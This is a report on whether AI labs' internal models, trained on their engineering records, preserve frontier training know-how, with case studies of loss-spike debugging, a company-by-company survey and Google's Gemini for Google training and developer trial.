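# AI Labs' Internal Models as Stores of Training Know-How

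## What a lab knows about training AI, and how models learn

An internal model is an AI model that a company has trained on its own records and keeps for its own staff. These records are the code repositories, design documents, code reviews, bug reports, incident and experiment logs, and staff chats that engineers produce as they work. At most companies such a model would be a convenience for programmers, but the records of a frontier lab, a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability, also describe how to build frontier AI. A model trained on them may contain some of that knowledge in a form that anyone with a copy of the model could use.

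That possibility matters for proposals for a pause, an agreed or imposed halt to training frontier models. If training stopped for five years, the people who do it would disperse to other jobs, and they have never written down everything they know. Would a model trained on the lab's records preserve what they knew, and who would hold that model? The first question depends on how text changes a model and on what training teams know.

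### How text changes a model

A language model is a program that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine the probability it gives to each possible next token. Pretraining, the long, general first stage of training, begins with random weights. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes the procedure as a loop. The model assigns a probability to each token of a passage, given the tokens before it. The training program computes a loss, which measures how bad the predictions were, and then adjusts the weights slightly to make the passage more likely. It then repeats these steps with more text.

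Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gives a small example of the loss. Take the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words, look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and take the negative natural logarithm. Averaged over all *T* tokens of a text, that is

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

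A model that gave "chocolate" a probability of one half would score 0.69 on that token, one that gave it one tenth would score 2.3, and one that was certain of it would score zero. This average is also called log-perplexity, and lower is better.

Each passage a model trains on moves its weights a little, and later passages move them again, so what survives of a single bug report is mostly whatever it had in common with other text. Exact wording can survive too, which researchers call memorization, and labs try to distinguish this from general learning when they measure progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes how OpenAI scores its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it holds out of training. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the OpenAI model of that name, quotes staff explaining that they use this code because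 it is not public, so it cannot already be in a model's training data. Training on internal records changes a model's weights, but scoring the model on them does not.

A model trained to predict a lab's records may learn some of the lab's know-how. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, holds that most methods in modern AI use an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, treats prediction and compression as equivalent). By this reasoning, a model can predict the next line of a lab's incident log well only if its weights reflect which symptoms tend to go with which causes. This is a reason to look for know-how in the weights, though it doesn't show how much is there.

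A company can give its records to a model at several points. The table gives the amounts of text for the largest of six models in a family built by the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) documents the family in unusual detail.

| Method | What it involves | Text used for the largest K2-Horizon model | Changes the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Predicting broad text: web pages, code, mathematics, scientific papers | 15.1 trillion tokens | Yes |
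| Mid-training | The same task on more selected data | About 1.9 trillion tokens | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | Further training of an existing model on a narrower set, such as worked demonstrations | 330 billion tokens | Yes |
| Retrieval | Looking up documents and placing them in the model's input when it answers | None | No |

*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that mid-training has no standard definition. Its working definition is a phase between pretraining and the narrower training that follows, usually longer than fine-tuning and with some general text still mixed in with the specialized text. The K2 Team stopped pretraining its largest model while the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, was still at its peak, and lowered the rate during mid-training. When a company adds text at that point, the weights are still moving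 a good deal.

Most labs also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training favors the attempts that succeed. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this later stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and be helpful, among other things. According to Raschka, pretraining supplies the knowledge and the later stages let the model access it. If that is roughly right, a company that wants a model to learn its records thoroughly would add them during pretraining.

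Retrieval, unlike all of these, depends on keeping the documents. If the archive of searchable records is deleted, a retrieval system has nothing to look up, but a trained model keeps whatever its weights absorbed. Those weights are also easy to carry. The largest K2-Horizon model is 758 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it.

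### What it takes to fix a loss spike

Training know-how is what people must know to train a frontier model successfully. It has four parts: written artifacts, such as code and configurations; recorded experience, such as experiment results, post-mortems and chats; unrecorded judgment; and the working environment of hardware, data and tools. People need all four to handle a common emergency in large training runs.

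The loss normally falls, steeply at first and then slowly, but occasionally it jumps. Near step 199,555 of one K2-Horizon run, it went from about 0.9 to about 18. A model that gave equal odds to each of the 250,624 tokens in its vocabulary would have a loss of about 12.4, so a model already trained on trillions of tokens was doing worse than random guessing. Many spikes pass within a few steps, but others ruin the run, and the loss chart alone may not show which kind a spike is or what caused it. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two early spikes to stretches of text with almost no variety, in one case a single token repeated from end to end. *COPUS* (2026) attributes some of its spikes to increases in batch size, the amount of text the model processes between updates.

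Marin, an open lab that publishes its work as it goes, had persistent loss spikes in 2025 while training a model with 32 billion weights. The team had scaled up the recipe from its earlier 8-billion-weight model. Spikes came more often than before, but the loss recovered each time. Most spikes followed an unusually large gradient, the calculated correction to the weights, so at about step 56,400 the team capped gradients more tightly. When that failed, they capped the weight updates themselves, and then had the program skip any update that looked abnormal. These changes may have made the spikes milder, but had not stopped them by step 80,000.

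The team next suspected the optimizer, which turns gradients into updates and carries running averages from step to step. They rebuilt its saved state, and training was stable for a few thousand steps before the instability returned. They then tried a different optimizer, but that run eventually became unstable too. That left the model's design, in particular its attention layers, which weigh how much each token bears on the others. The team added QK-Norm, which rescales the quantities attention compares, and restarted from the weights of step 80,000. The loss recovered within about 10 billion tokens and the spikes disappeared.

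The success of QK-Norm is better evidence of how to fix the problem than of what caused it. Marin's retrospective notes that Meta's Llama 3 team seems to have trained much larger models without QK-Norm, so different settings might also have worked.

**Written artifacts.** In Marin's configuration tables, the model that failed and the model that worked have the same dimensions and differ only in the QK-Norm entry. An engineer who inherited the second table could build a stable model without learning why that entry mattered. Other artifacts are harder to reuse on a different model. The K2 Team's software checks the loss every 30 minutes and rewinds the run if the loss exceeds 0.97 on ten consecutive steps and exceeds 1.2 on at least one of them. Those thresholds fit the loss range of that one run, so on another model the same code could trigger constantly or never until someone who understood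 it chose new numbers.

**Recorded experience.** Marin's issue threads and retrospective record the reason for the QK-Norm entry and the remedies that failed. They also record mistaken reasoning. Working notes from the time show that the team was reassured by how far the model was ahead of its other test models for the same amount of computing. Ordinary publications leave most of this out. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) criticizes research reports for showing only what worked and omitting the loss spikes and late-night debugging. One of its examples is a bug that gave processors the same random seed when each needed a different one. According to the *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), the Hugging Face team found the bug after a trillion tokens and had to restart the run.

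Records can also preserve bad advice. *COPUS* recounts that when Google trained its PaLM model, which had roughly 20 loss spikes, the team went back about 100 steps each time and skipped the batch of text that had set off the spike. But *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) reports an experiment in which skipping such batches only delayed the next spike, and it locates the instability in the weights and the optimizer's state. A model trained mainly on older logs might well recommend skipping batches.

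**Unrecorded judgment.** While Marin's spikes were still mild, outsiders who could see the same data disagreed about them. Some told the team the run was doomed, some hedged, and others thought the charts looked acceptable. The team had considered QK-Norm at the outset but left it out, a choice it attributed in its retrospective to "some hubris" after the smaller model's smooth run. We know this because somebody chose to write it down. Much of the skill involved is tacit knowledge, which people use but have not written down and perhaps could not.

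The K2-Horizon spike shows the limits of the written procedure. After the automatic restart, five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked there. Rolling back to step 196,000 got the run past that point. The run had trouble again near step 200,520, and the software restarted it from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of the training state) more than forty times before a rollback to step 200,000 solved the problem. The rollback that worked was about 3,500 steps in the first case and 500 in the second. The team deliberately has an engineer decide how far to roll back.

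Frontier labs publish little, so there is less evidence from them, but it points the same way. In the GPT-4.5 talk, OpenAI's staff were asked how often a run looks really bad and turns out fine, and they said about half the time. They also described a crash that happened once in every hundred or thousand steps, which they kept investigating even though it was "very easy to dismiss". A log can record the decision to keep investigating, but it may not contain what made an experienced person suspicious.

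**The working environment.** Marin's batch size dropped from 8,192 sequences to 7,680 for about 2,500 steps, then returned to 8,192. The team had lost one of its four groups of processors and needed a number that divides by three. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) adds that a later move to older chips required a change in how the program managed memory. Hardware can also produce a false symptom. After moving to a different cluster, the Mellum2 engineers saw one of their loss measures shift, though the model's behavior had not changed. They worked out that the software was averaging over a different number of processors.

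Problems with data cause similar confusion. Near step 190,000, Marin's training loss shifted again because a poor shuffling method had grouped related documents together. Anyone who remembered the earlier crisis might have blamed the attention layers, but this time the loss on separate test text stayed steady, which suggested that the data was responsible. The same run produced a strange result on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, because test questions had ended up in the training data. The team had corrected the code to drop the file containing them, but the cluster still held a cached copy from before the correction, so someone reading only the code would have concluded that the file was gone.

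Training on records therefore captures the four parts unevenly. Artifacts and recorded experience are already text. A model can learn judgment only to the extent that people argue and explain themselves in writing, so chats and code reviews are more valuable than they look. It can hold a description of the environment, which may be outdated, but not the chips themselves.

### Why a pause raises the stakes

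A pause can last for a fixed time or until some condition is met, such as experts agreeing that the risk has fallen far enough. Finke (2026) observes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that most proposals are for a temporary pause, because a permanent one would give up the benefits of AI as well as avoid the dangers. In Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, the United States and China pause in 2035 and restart in 2040.

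Anyone who wants that restart to be orderly has a reason to preserve know-how. Without it, new teams would have to relearn what their predecessors had also learned by accident, using expensive machines and systems that governments had thought dangerous enough to stop. But the same know-how could also be used to restart early, before it was lawful. Finke warns that developers who expect a fixed-term agreement to lapse could spend the final part of its term preparing, and a working store of training know-how would make that preparation quicker.

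People who worry about cheating during a pause focus on how long a violator would need to catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country that has halted and a follower, six months behind, that secretly continues. The follower needs 12 months to reach the frozen frontier at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months two years in, because the stock of computing power keeps growing. That leaves the leader less time to detect the breach and respond. These figures illustrate a scenario and are not estimates for any real country. Gan's equations do not include know-how preserved in a model as a separate quantity, but it would plausibly also shorten the time needed, by sparing a violator failed runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would restrict research during a halt for a related reason, citing a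 threefold yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a given capability.

The records may help a violator more than a lab restarting after a pause. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, which would multiply it about a thousandfold over a five-year pause. A lab restarting at that scale would be well outside the range of its old records, and Marin's recipe broke down on a model only four times the size of the one it came from. A violator who only wanted to reach the frozen frontier would be repeating runs much like those in the records. Knowledge of the environment would be the hardest thing to supply, because a hidden facility with different chips would have faults that no earlier team had logged.

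## Which models count as internal models, and which labs have them

A model counts as internal if the company trained the weights on internal records and reserves the model for its own staff. The training records affect what know-how the model could contain, and the access restriction affects who could get at it.

Worked examples that labs pay people to write purely for training don't count as internal records, because they show how an expert handles a set task rather than what happened when the lab trained its last model. Access to a model can also change quickly. A company can release a model it had kept for staff, or create a staff-only version of a model it already sells by training that model further on private data.

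### Four hard cases

A model trained without a lab's internal records is not an internal model in this report's sense, even if it is unreleased. People often call a model internal simply because outsiders can't use it. The chart of OpenAI's scores that Cotra and Denain published in November 2026 uses the term this way for one model, which is drawn as a hollow square and left out of the trend line. That model meets the access test for as long as OpenAI holds it back, but the chart doesn't show what it was trained on. If its training data included no internal records, it could still help someone train frontier AI by reasoning from public research, but it would have to rediscover the lab's own lessons.

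**Gemini 3 Pro is a public model partly trained on internal data.** Google has sold access to it since November 2025. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists, among the training data, datasets that Google generates in its business operations or gets "directly from its workforce". Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), a disclosure required by European Union law, repeats this for the whole Gemini 3 Pro family. These models fail the access test. Whether they pass the training test is unclear, because the wording could cover engineering records, exercises that staff wrote for the purpose, or something else. If the training data did include engineering records, any paying customer could query a model trained on some of them, and guarding the staff-only models during a pause would not be enough.

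A general model that only retrieves company files fails the training test, because it wasn't trained on them. Suppose an engineer asks why one configuration has QK-Norm switched on. The software retrieves the team's retrospective on the loss spikes, and the model answers from it, perhaps as well as a model trained on the same files would. A company can also give retrieval to a model it has trained on its records, so a good answer doesn't show whether the knowledge came from training or retrieval. To find out, someone would have to cut off access to the files and ask again.

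In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Tag, an assistant that works inside the workplace chat program Slack. Employees summon it by typing its name. It reads the conversation, breaks the task into steps and retains context over time, according to Reuters' *Anthropic launches Claude Tag in Slack with plans for wider rollout* (2026). Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic debuts Claude Tag*, adds that a team shares a single Claude identity, so one person can pick up a task that another left unfinished. With permission, it can search other Slack channels too. In its ambient mode, it also joins conversations unprompted to flag something important or remind people of things they may have forgotten.

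Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, argues that such an assistant becomes the main store of a team's tacit knowledge. Claude Tag's design makes this plausible. A team's tacit knowledge is normally spread across several people, each of whom has seen only part of the work. The assistant can follow every conversation in its channels and can retain what it learns after any team member leaves. People working with it also write down things they would leave unsaid among colleagues. For example, an engineer who would once have restarted a run from an older checkpoint without telling anyone now has to tell the assistant which checkpoint to use, and perhaps why.

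The assistant can't remember a hunch that an engineer never mentions. Administrators also decide which channels each Claude identity can see. Wheatley gives the example of a legal department assistant that is kept out of the engineering team's channel. A large company could therefore end up with dozens of partial memories and no main store.

Claude Tag fails the training test. Wheatley describes its memory as a layer that Anthropic added, which suggests that the model consults stored text and that its weights are unchanged. A thief who copied only the weights would get none of the team's knowledge. But if Narayanan is right, an inspector who looked only for internal models during a pause could miss the lab's best store of know-how. The classification would change if a company later trained a staff-only model on the assistant's stored memory.

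### The public record, company by company

In the table, "documented" means that a company or its engineers have published the fact, "reported" means that it comes from journalists, and "undisclosed" means that neither has established it.

| Company and model or program | Trained on internal records? | Reserved for staff? | Internal model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google: Gemini for Google | Documented | Documented | Yes |
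| Google: Goose (2024) | Reported | Reported | Yes, if the reporting is right |
| Google: new coding models (2026) | Reported plan | Reported plan | Planned |
| Microsoft: coding models | Reported plan | Undisclosed | Unknown |
| Meta: Model Capability Initiative | Collection documented, use in training unclear | Undisclosed | None known |
| xAI | Reported, without detail | Undisclosed | Unknown |
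| Unnamed company: 92-billion-parameter model | Undisclosed | Documented | Unproven |
| OpenAI | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | None known |
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 5 | Documented as a possibility | No | No |

Google has the longest record of internal models. In February 2024 the Business Insider reporter Hugh Langley obtained internal documents about Goose, a staff-only language model. One document described it as "trained on the sum total of 25 years of engineering expertise at Google" (Langley, 2024, *Google quietly launches internal AI model named 'Goose'*). That description reads like promotion and doesn't specify which records were used. Goose was a descendant of Gemini, Google's main family of models, and could answer questions about Google's own technologies and write code for the company's internal systems. It could take in about 28,000 tokens at a time, probably no more than a few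 thousand lines of code, so much of its information about those systems presumably came from training. Langley also found it unclear whether Goose was fully working.

Google has since documented a model that passes both tests. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) reports that Google trained this model, Gemini for Google, on a trillion tokens of proprietary data. Android Authority's *Skeptical of AI-coded software?* (2026) relays an April report, based on three people with knowledge of the plans, that Google was assembling a "strike team" to build better coding models. Engineers at Google DeepMind had concluded that Anthropic's latest coding models were better than their own. In a leaked memo, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin urged staff to "turn our models into primary developers". Google reportedly intends to train some of the new models on its private code for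 internal use, and cannot release models trained that way.

If that restriction is real, the two tests are connected at Google, because a model trained on the private code has to stay internal. One likely reason for the restriction is that a model can reproduce passages it has memorized. The restriction would also mean that the "workforce" data in the public Gemini models can't include Google's main body of code.

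The technology news site The Information reported in *How Microsoft, Meta, xAI Get AI Training Data From Their Employees* that Microsoft's leaders think they can develop coding models from the proprietary code of the company's roughly 100,000 software engineers, including code they are writing now. The article presents this code as an advantage over Anthropic and Cursor, which have eroded the early lead of Microsoft's GitHub Copilot. Microsoft may be planning to win back customers with such a model, which would then pass the training test but fail the access test because people outside the company could use it. The headline also names xAI, but it does not establish what data xAI's employees supply or whether xAI keeps any resulting model for staff.

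In April 2026, Meta told its American staff that it would collect their mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and screenshots under a program called the Model Capability Initiative. Meta wanted to build agents that carry out everyday computer tasks. *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its models needed "real examples of how people actually use" computers. When an employee asked about opting out, the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, replied that there was no such option on a work laptop, according to Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026). More than 1,500 people signed a petition, and by early June Meta was letting staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption.

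Later that month, some of the recorded data became accessible across the company. TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project* (2026) reports that it included private conversations, transcriptions and information about people's performance. Meta said it had no indication that employees had improperly accessed any data, and suspended the program while it investigated. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) still described the program as suspended in mid-September.

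It isn't clear that any of this data reached a model, and Token Runner found that the accounts contradict each other. Clicks on drop-down menus would teach a model to operate software, which is different from working out why a training run failed. The conversations and transcriptions could be more revealing, depending on whose they were. Meta said it aimed to help people with everyday tasks, so the intended models may have been products, which would fail the access test.

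By contrast, there is clear evidence about who uses the 92-billion-parameter model (parameters are also called weights), but little about its data. *Software Engineering LLMs* (Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a coding model that serves more than 100,000 internal developers at a large international technology company, which the paper doesn't name. One author works at Huawei Technologies Canada, which suggests that the company may be Huawei but doesn't establish it.

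The team ran its experiment on 306 public Python projects, without needing the company's private code. It used standard programming tools to make small restructurings, nearly all of them renamings that had to carry through every file. The team turned each restructuring into a task with automatic checks, had another company's model attempt the tasks, and kept 4,572 successful attempts. Training on those attempts raised the 92-billion-parameter model's success rate on a restructuring benchmark from 43% to 61%. The company's earlier coding data, which totaled 15.66 billion tokens, may well include internal records, but the company has not disclosed the full mixture, so the model has not been shown to meet the training test.

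The added text came to only 0.46% of the earlier coding data, so a fairly small body of material can noticeably change what a model does well. A lab's incident logs might matter even if they are small enough for people to dismiss, although raw logs are much messier than demonstrations that a team has checked one by one. The model is well behind the frontier. It solved 62% of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a test built from real software issues, before the extra training and 67% after it, while Ebrahimi and colleagues cite scores above 96% for leading models in a different setup. Its usefulness as a store of know-how would depend more on the company's records than on its general ability.

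### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclose

Neither company has announced a model that passes both tests. Their disclosures mostly concern public models, and the European summaries apply to models that a company places on the European market, so a model kept inside the company could easily go unmentioned.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists the training sources as public information, data from partners, and information that users or "human trainers and researchers provide or generate". The quoted phrase could include OpenAI's own researchers, but it doesn't identify any internal records. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI and its vendors create data to improve the model on many kinds of task, and that they hired experienced professionals to produce examples of knowledge work. This material was made for training, and the summary does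 not mention OpenAI's repositories, incident logs or staff chats.

These documents leave open whether OpenAI trains on its own code, apart from the sample it holds out for scoring. If it did, its models would probably predict the held-out code better even if they hadn't improved in general, since code from one company tends to share names, libraries and habits. Anyone who uses those scores to track AI progress therefore has a reason to ask whether OpenAI does this.

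Anthropic has disclosed slightly more. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the company as saying that the training data for its Claude 4 models included "data we generated internally at Anthropic". Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, states that the company may use data derived from its employees' use of "internal-only model versions".

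That could mean as little as ratings of the answers, or it could mean much more. Android Authority reports that Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding product, has said AI creates nearly all of the company's code. If employees do most of their engineering by instructing a model, their sessions with it contain the code, error messages, failed attempts and corrections. Those sessions would be unusually complete internal records, though Claude Opus 5 is a public model.

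According to the summaries, Anthropic generated some of Claude Opus 5's training text with models that are not on the market, OpenAI uses specialized internal models for the same purpose, and Google may use fine-tuned versions of its internal models. None of the three says that these models had learned from internal records. If one had, the text it wrote could pass on some of what it learned to a public model, even if the public model's training data contained no company documents.

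### A market in workplace records

The Chinese business outlet 科创板日报 reports in *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026) that Mercor, a data supplier to OpenAI and Anthropic, has begun trying to buy such records from startups that have failed or been acquired. Eight days after the software startup Warmly announced its sale to HubSpot, Mercor offered up to $300,000 for its Slack chats, GitHub records, project-management data, shared files and meeting transcripts. Warmly's founder turned down this and several similar approaches. Another data company, Protege, had handled at least $100 million in data deals by August 2026, up from about $30 million in the same period a year earlier.

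In the article's example of what buyers want, a support ticket records that an employee can't log in to a website, engineers discuss the cause on Slack, an email gives the solution, and GitHub holds the code change. Together, these records show how people solved the problem, which the final code alone would not. Marin's issue threads preserve the same kind of sequence for its loss spikes.

The prices are only a rough guide to what a lab's own records are worth, because Mercor's figure was an offer that nobody accepted, and buyers want these records to train agents for office work in general. Still, if the chats and files of a small startup can attract $300,000, a frontier lab has an obvious reason to use its own. Privacy is an obstacle whether a company sells its records or a lab uses its own. A flight attendants' union has objected to one such use of workplace data. In WIRED's *AI Companies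 Really, Really Want to Buy Your Work Files and Emails*, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which supports the attendants in court, says that anonymizing the data may not fully solve the problem.

### Do the data include records of AI training?

No company is known to have said it trained an internal model on its AI experiment logs, post-mortems of failed training runs, or the chats of the people who ran them. Public accounts refer to general software records: code, code reviews, activity in programming tools, and "engineering expertise". Such records would teach a model how a company builds software, but only some of that concerns training frontier AI.

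Google's private code may be a partial exception. It very likely includes code that Google uses to train Gemini, and if so, a model trained on all of it would have seen real training code. The strike team's reported leader, Sebastian Borgeaud, previously led pretraining at DeepMind, so he would know which records matter. But the team's reported purpose is to improve coding, and code covers mainly the written artifacts among the four parts of training know-how. Anthropic's employee sessions could come closer to covering recorded experience and judgment if the company uses the full text and the employees include those who train its models.

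Labs also have a reason to leave these records out. A training recipe is among a lab's most valuable secrets, and a model trained on it could reveal it to any developer who queries the model. Meta's exposure of its own staff's data in June shows how easily material gathered for training can reach the wrong colleagues. A lab could reduce this risk by training a separate model for its pretraining team alone, and outsiders would be unlikely to hear about it.

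## How Google trained a model on its own engineering records

More is public about Gemini for Google than about any other internal model. Google made it by further training a version of Gemini on about a trillion tokens of its own records. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering*, which the team posted in May 2026, describes the data, the training method, several mistakes and a trial with 29,000 developers. Google wanted help with ordinary software engineering, so the model is a better guide to how a lab could train a model on its records than to what such a model would know about training frontier AI.

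### The records

Google keeps its code in a single repository of billions of lines. That code relies on storage systems, databases and schedulers that Google built, and engineers write and review it with Google's own tools. A model trained on public text learns little about this. Google's tools also log what the engineers do.

Google was training models on its engineering logs well before Gemini for Google. *AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, 2024) describes a collection of small code edits, build results, corrections to pasted code, review comments and the edits made in response. By June 2024, Google's engineers were resolving more than 8% of review comments with AI help. The company planned to combine the logged data with Gemini, and Gemini for Google appears to be the result.

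The team sorted its records into six kinds. The shares below come from an example mixture the team published, so the real proportions may differ.

| Kind of record | What it contains | Share of sample mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Code generation | Code by Google developers, in single files and groups of files | 25% |
| Activity timelines | Tools used, searches made and documentation opened, in order | 23% |
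| Issues and fixes | Build errors, failed tests, bugs and style violations, with the edits that fixed them | 22% |
| Change generation | Proposed code changes, their descriptions, reviewers' comments and the responses | 20% |
| Knowledge | Technical documentation, design documents, programming references, internal questions and answers | 5% |
| Logs and performance | Production events, traces of requests between servers, edits that saved processing time or memory | 5% |

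Only a quarter of the sample is finished code. Another 65% shows people changing code, fixing it or looking things up, which is closer to the experience recorded in Marin's issue threads than to its configuration files. The timelines may also contain traces of tacit knowledge. An engineer with a hunch about a fault will open some pages and skip others, and the timeline records which pages they opened and in what order, but not why.

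Documentation and Q&A, where engineers explain themselves most fully, make up 5% of the training mixture. The team chose the proportions by training smaller models on different mixtures and comparing their results on tests, most of which involved writing or editing code. A lab that wanted to preserve know-how would use different tests and might well end up with far more explanation in the mixture.

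### From a code review to a training example

When a Google engineer proposes a change, a colleague reviews it and comments on particular lines, and the author then edits the code in response. Suppose the reviewer notices that a function reads the same file on every pass through a loop, and asks the author to read it once beforehand. The team turned each such exchange into a set of three items:

$$(C_{\text{initial}},\ \text{comment},\ C_{\text{final}})$$

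The old code and the comment become the model's input. Its task is to predict the difference between the old code and the new, written as a diff, a compact list of lines to remove and lines to add. Ordinary pretraining scores a model on every token of a passage, but here the team masked the input so that only the tokens of the edit count. If Δ is the diff, the loss for one example is

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{|\Delta|}\sum_{t=1}^{|\Delta|} \ln p(\Delta_t \mid C_{\text{initial}},\ \text{comment},\ \Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_{t-1})$$

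Because of the masking, the model isn't scored on predicting the reviewer's comment, so it learns how authors respond to an objection and much less about why the reviewer objected. A lab that wanted to train judgment could instead supply the code and score the model on the comment. That would be closer to the skill Marin's team needed when its loss charts began to look odd.

Build failures supply similar examples, with an error message in place of a reviewer's comment. A build turns source code into a working program, and it fails if the code contains certain errors. Google's code editor saves a series of snapshots as an engineer works. In the team's illustration, the build fails at snapshot 2 and succeeds at snapshot 5. The software treats everything that changed between those snapshots as the fix and pairs it with the error message from snapshot 2. The team extracted millions of these examples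 without anyone labeling them by hand.

Some pairs will include unrelated edits that an engineer made while fixing a build. But a build either succeeds or fails, usually soon after the edit. Training runs seldom give such a clear result. Software that looked for the first success after a failure would have recorded Marin's rebuilt optimizer state as a fix, although the instability soon returned.

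The team prepared other records differently. For code completion, it cut files into three parts and trained the model to fill in the middle one. For performance work, it found changes that engineers had linked to savings in time, processing or memory, and paired them with the inefficient code they replaced. It also used traces from Dapper, a Google system that follows a request from one server to the next. The traces come closer than the other records to describing Google's working environment, since they show which services depend on each other and where delays build up. Neither is easy to see from the code.

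A finished change doesn't show the steps its author took, so the team generated plausible ones for past changes, including searches, files opened and reasoning, in a format called ReAct that alternates between reasoning and action. Because these steps are reconstructed, a model trained on them can learn steps that nobody took, such as a series of searches when the engineer really found the problem through a chance conversation.

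Adding the ReAct data before the final stages of training made the model worse at calling software tools. The team attributes this to a wordy style of reasoning the model had picked up, which interfered with the exact syntax that tool calls require. Early attempts to arrange the internal data in Google's own custom formats also caused problems, and the team had more success when it copied the formats used in Gemini's original training.

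### Keeping what the model already knew

Training a model on a large amount of new text can wipe out abilities it had before, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This happened on the team's first attempt, when it took Gemini as it stood at the end of pretraining and continued training it on internal data. The resulting model handled Google's existing code very well but was much worse at general tasks. The table shows the percentage of problems each version solved on its first try.

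| Version | Data science | Writing code from a description | Competitive programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 45.8 | 74.6 | 16.6 |
| Simple continued training | 11.9 | 36.3 | 1.3 |
| Revised method, with mid-training | 39.0 | 70.3 | 12.0 |

Simple continued training cut the model's competitive programming score by more than 90%. The revised method preserved 72% of that score, 85% of the data science score, and 94% of the score for writing code from a description.

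The revised method starts from an earlier checkpoint, saved before the last phase of Gemini's pretraining, and mixes some of Gemini's original training data in with the internal records. The weights are still changing substantially at that checkpoint, so they can adjust to the old and new material together. Mixing in the original data, a technique called data replay, works more directly. Whenever the model gets worse at general text, its loss on that text rises, and training pushes the weights back. The team reported only the combined result, so how much each change contributed is unknown.

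Forgetting on this scale isn't inevitable. *ChipNeMo* (Liu, Ene and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar but smaller effort at the chip company Nvidia. Nvidia continued training three of Meta's Llama 2 models on 23.1 billion tokens of its design files, documentation, bug summaries and other records, along with a little public text. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the largest model's score rose from 68.6 to 69.4, while the middle one's fell from 55.4 to 53.4.

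Nvidia's engineers used a very low learning rate. When they tried one 60 times higher on the smallest model, its MMLU score was 26.6, compared with 44.6 at the lower rate. Its score on questions about chip design, the subject they were trying to teach it, was also roughly half as high. Its programming improved slightly, so a coding test alone would not have shown the damage.

Gentle training can also teach very little. In *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts* (2026), continued pretraining left the models' general language ability essentially unchanged, but the gains on software-engineering text were small and mostly inconclusive. Google had over forty times as much internal text as Nvidia, so its model had more to learn but was also at greater risk of forgetting what it already knew.

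Google's team also had trouble with Gemini's mixture-of-experts design, in which a router sends each token to a few of many smaller networks called experts. Software normally keeps the load fairly even, but Google's internal data was so uniform that the router kept favoring certain experts and the system dropped tokens. Scores stopped improving about 45% of the way through the run. The team customized the routing to fix this but didn't publish the details. Training an internal model evidently takes know-how of its own, some of which also stays inside the company.

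In the final stage, post-training, the team combined Gemini's usual examples with records of Google employees using AI tools. In one set of logs, a developer highlights some code and types an instruction, the model proposes an edit, and the developer accepts, rejects or rewrites it. Other sets came from code migrations, database queries and employees' questions to internal chatbots. Employees volunteered or checked some of this material, and the team took the rest from anonymized logs. Experts then reviewed the examples.

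A rewrite is especially informative because it shows what an experienced person thought was wrong with a plausible answer. A company that keeps these logs also gets new training data each time its staff correct the current model.

This method favors companies that already train frontier models, because it requires a checkpoint from before the end of pretraining and some of the original training data. Google had both. A company that licensed only a finished model would have to start from that model, as Google did in its first attempt, and either accept the forgetting or train as cautiously as Nvidia did. Nvidia's approach at least took little compute. Adapting its largest model took 20,500 processor-hours, just under a week on 128 processors, which was less than 1.5% of the compute needed to pretrain that model from scratch.

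### Seven days with 29,000 developers

In September 2025, Google tested the model by randomly assigning 29,000 of its developers to either Gemini for Google or the ordinary Gemini it was based on, without telling them which they had. Most were using a coding agent, which plans a task, edits several files and corrects itself after running tests. The team analyzed seven full working days. The Pro version, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, accounted for 97% of use, and a faster version, Flash, accounted for the rest.

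| Measure | Gemini for Google relative to ordinary Gemini |
|---|---|
| Conversational iterations | 23.1% fewer |
| Time per turn | 8.9% shorter |
| Blocks of suggested code that developers accepted | 4.5% higher rate |
| Lines of suggested code that developers accepted | 4.5% higher rate |
| Submitted changes that used the agent | 11% to 14% more |
| Survival of accepted code | 16.8% higher rate |

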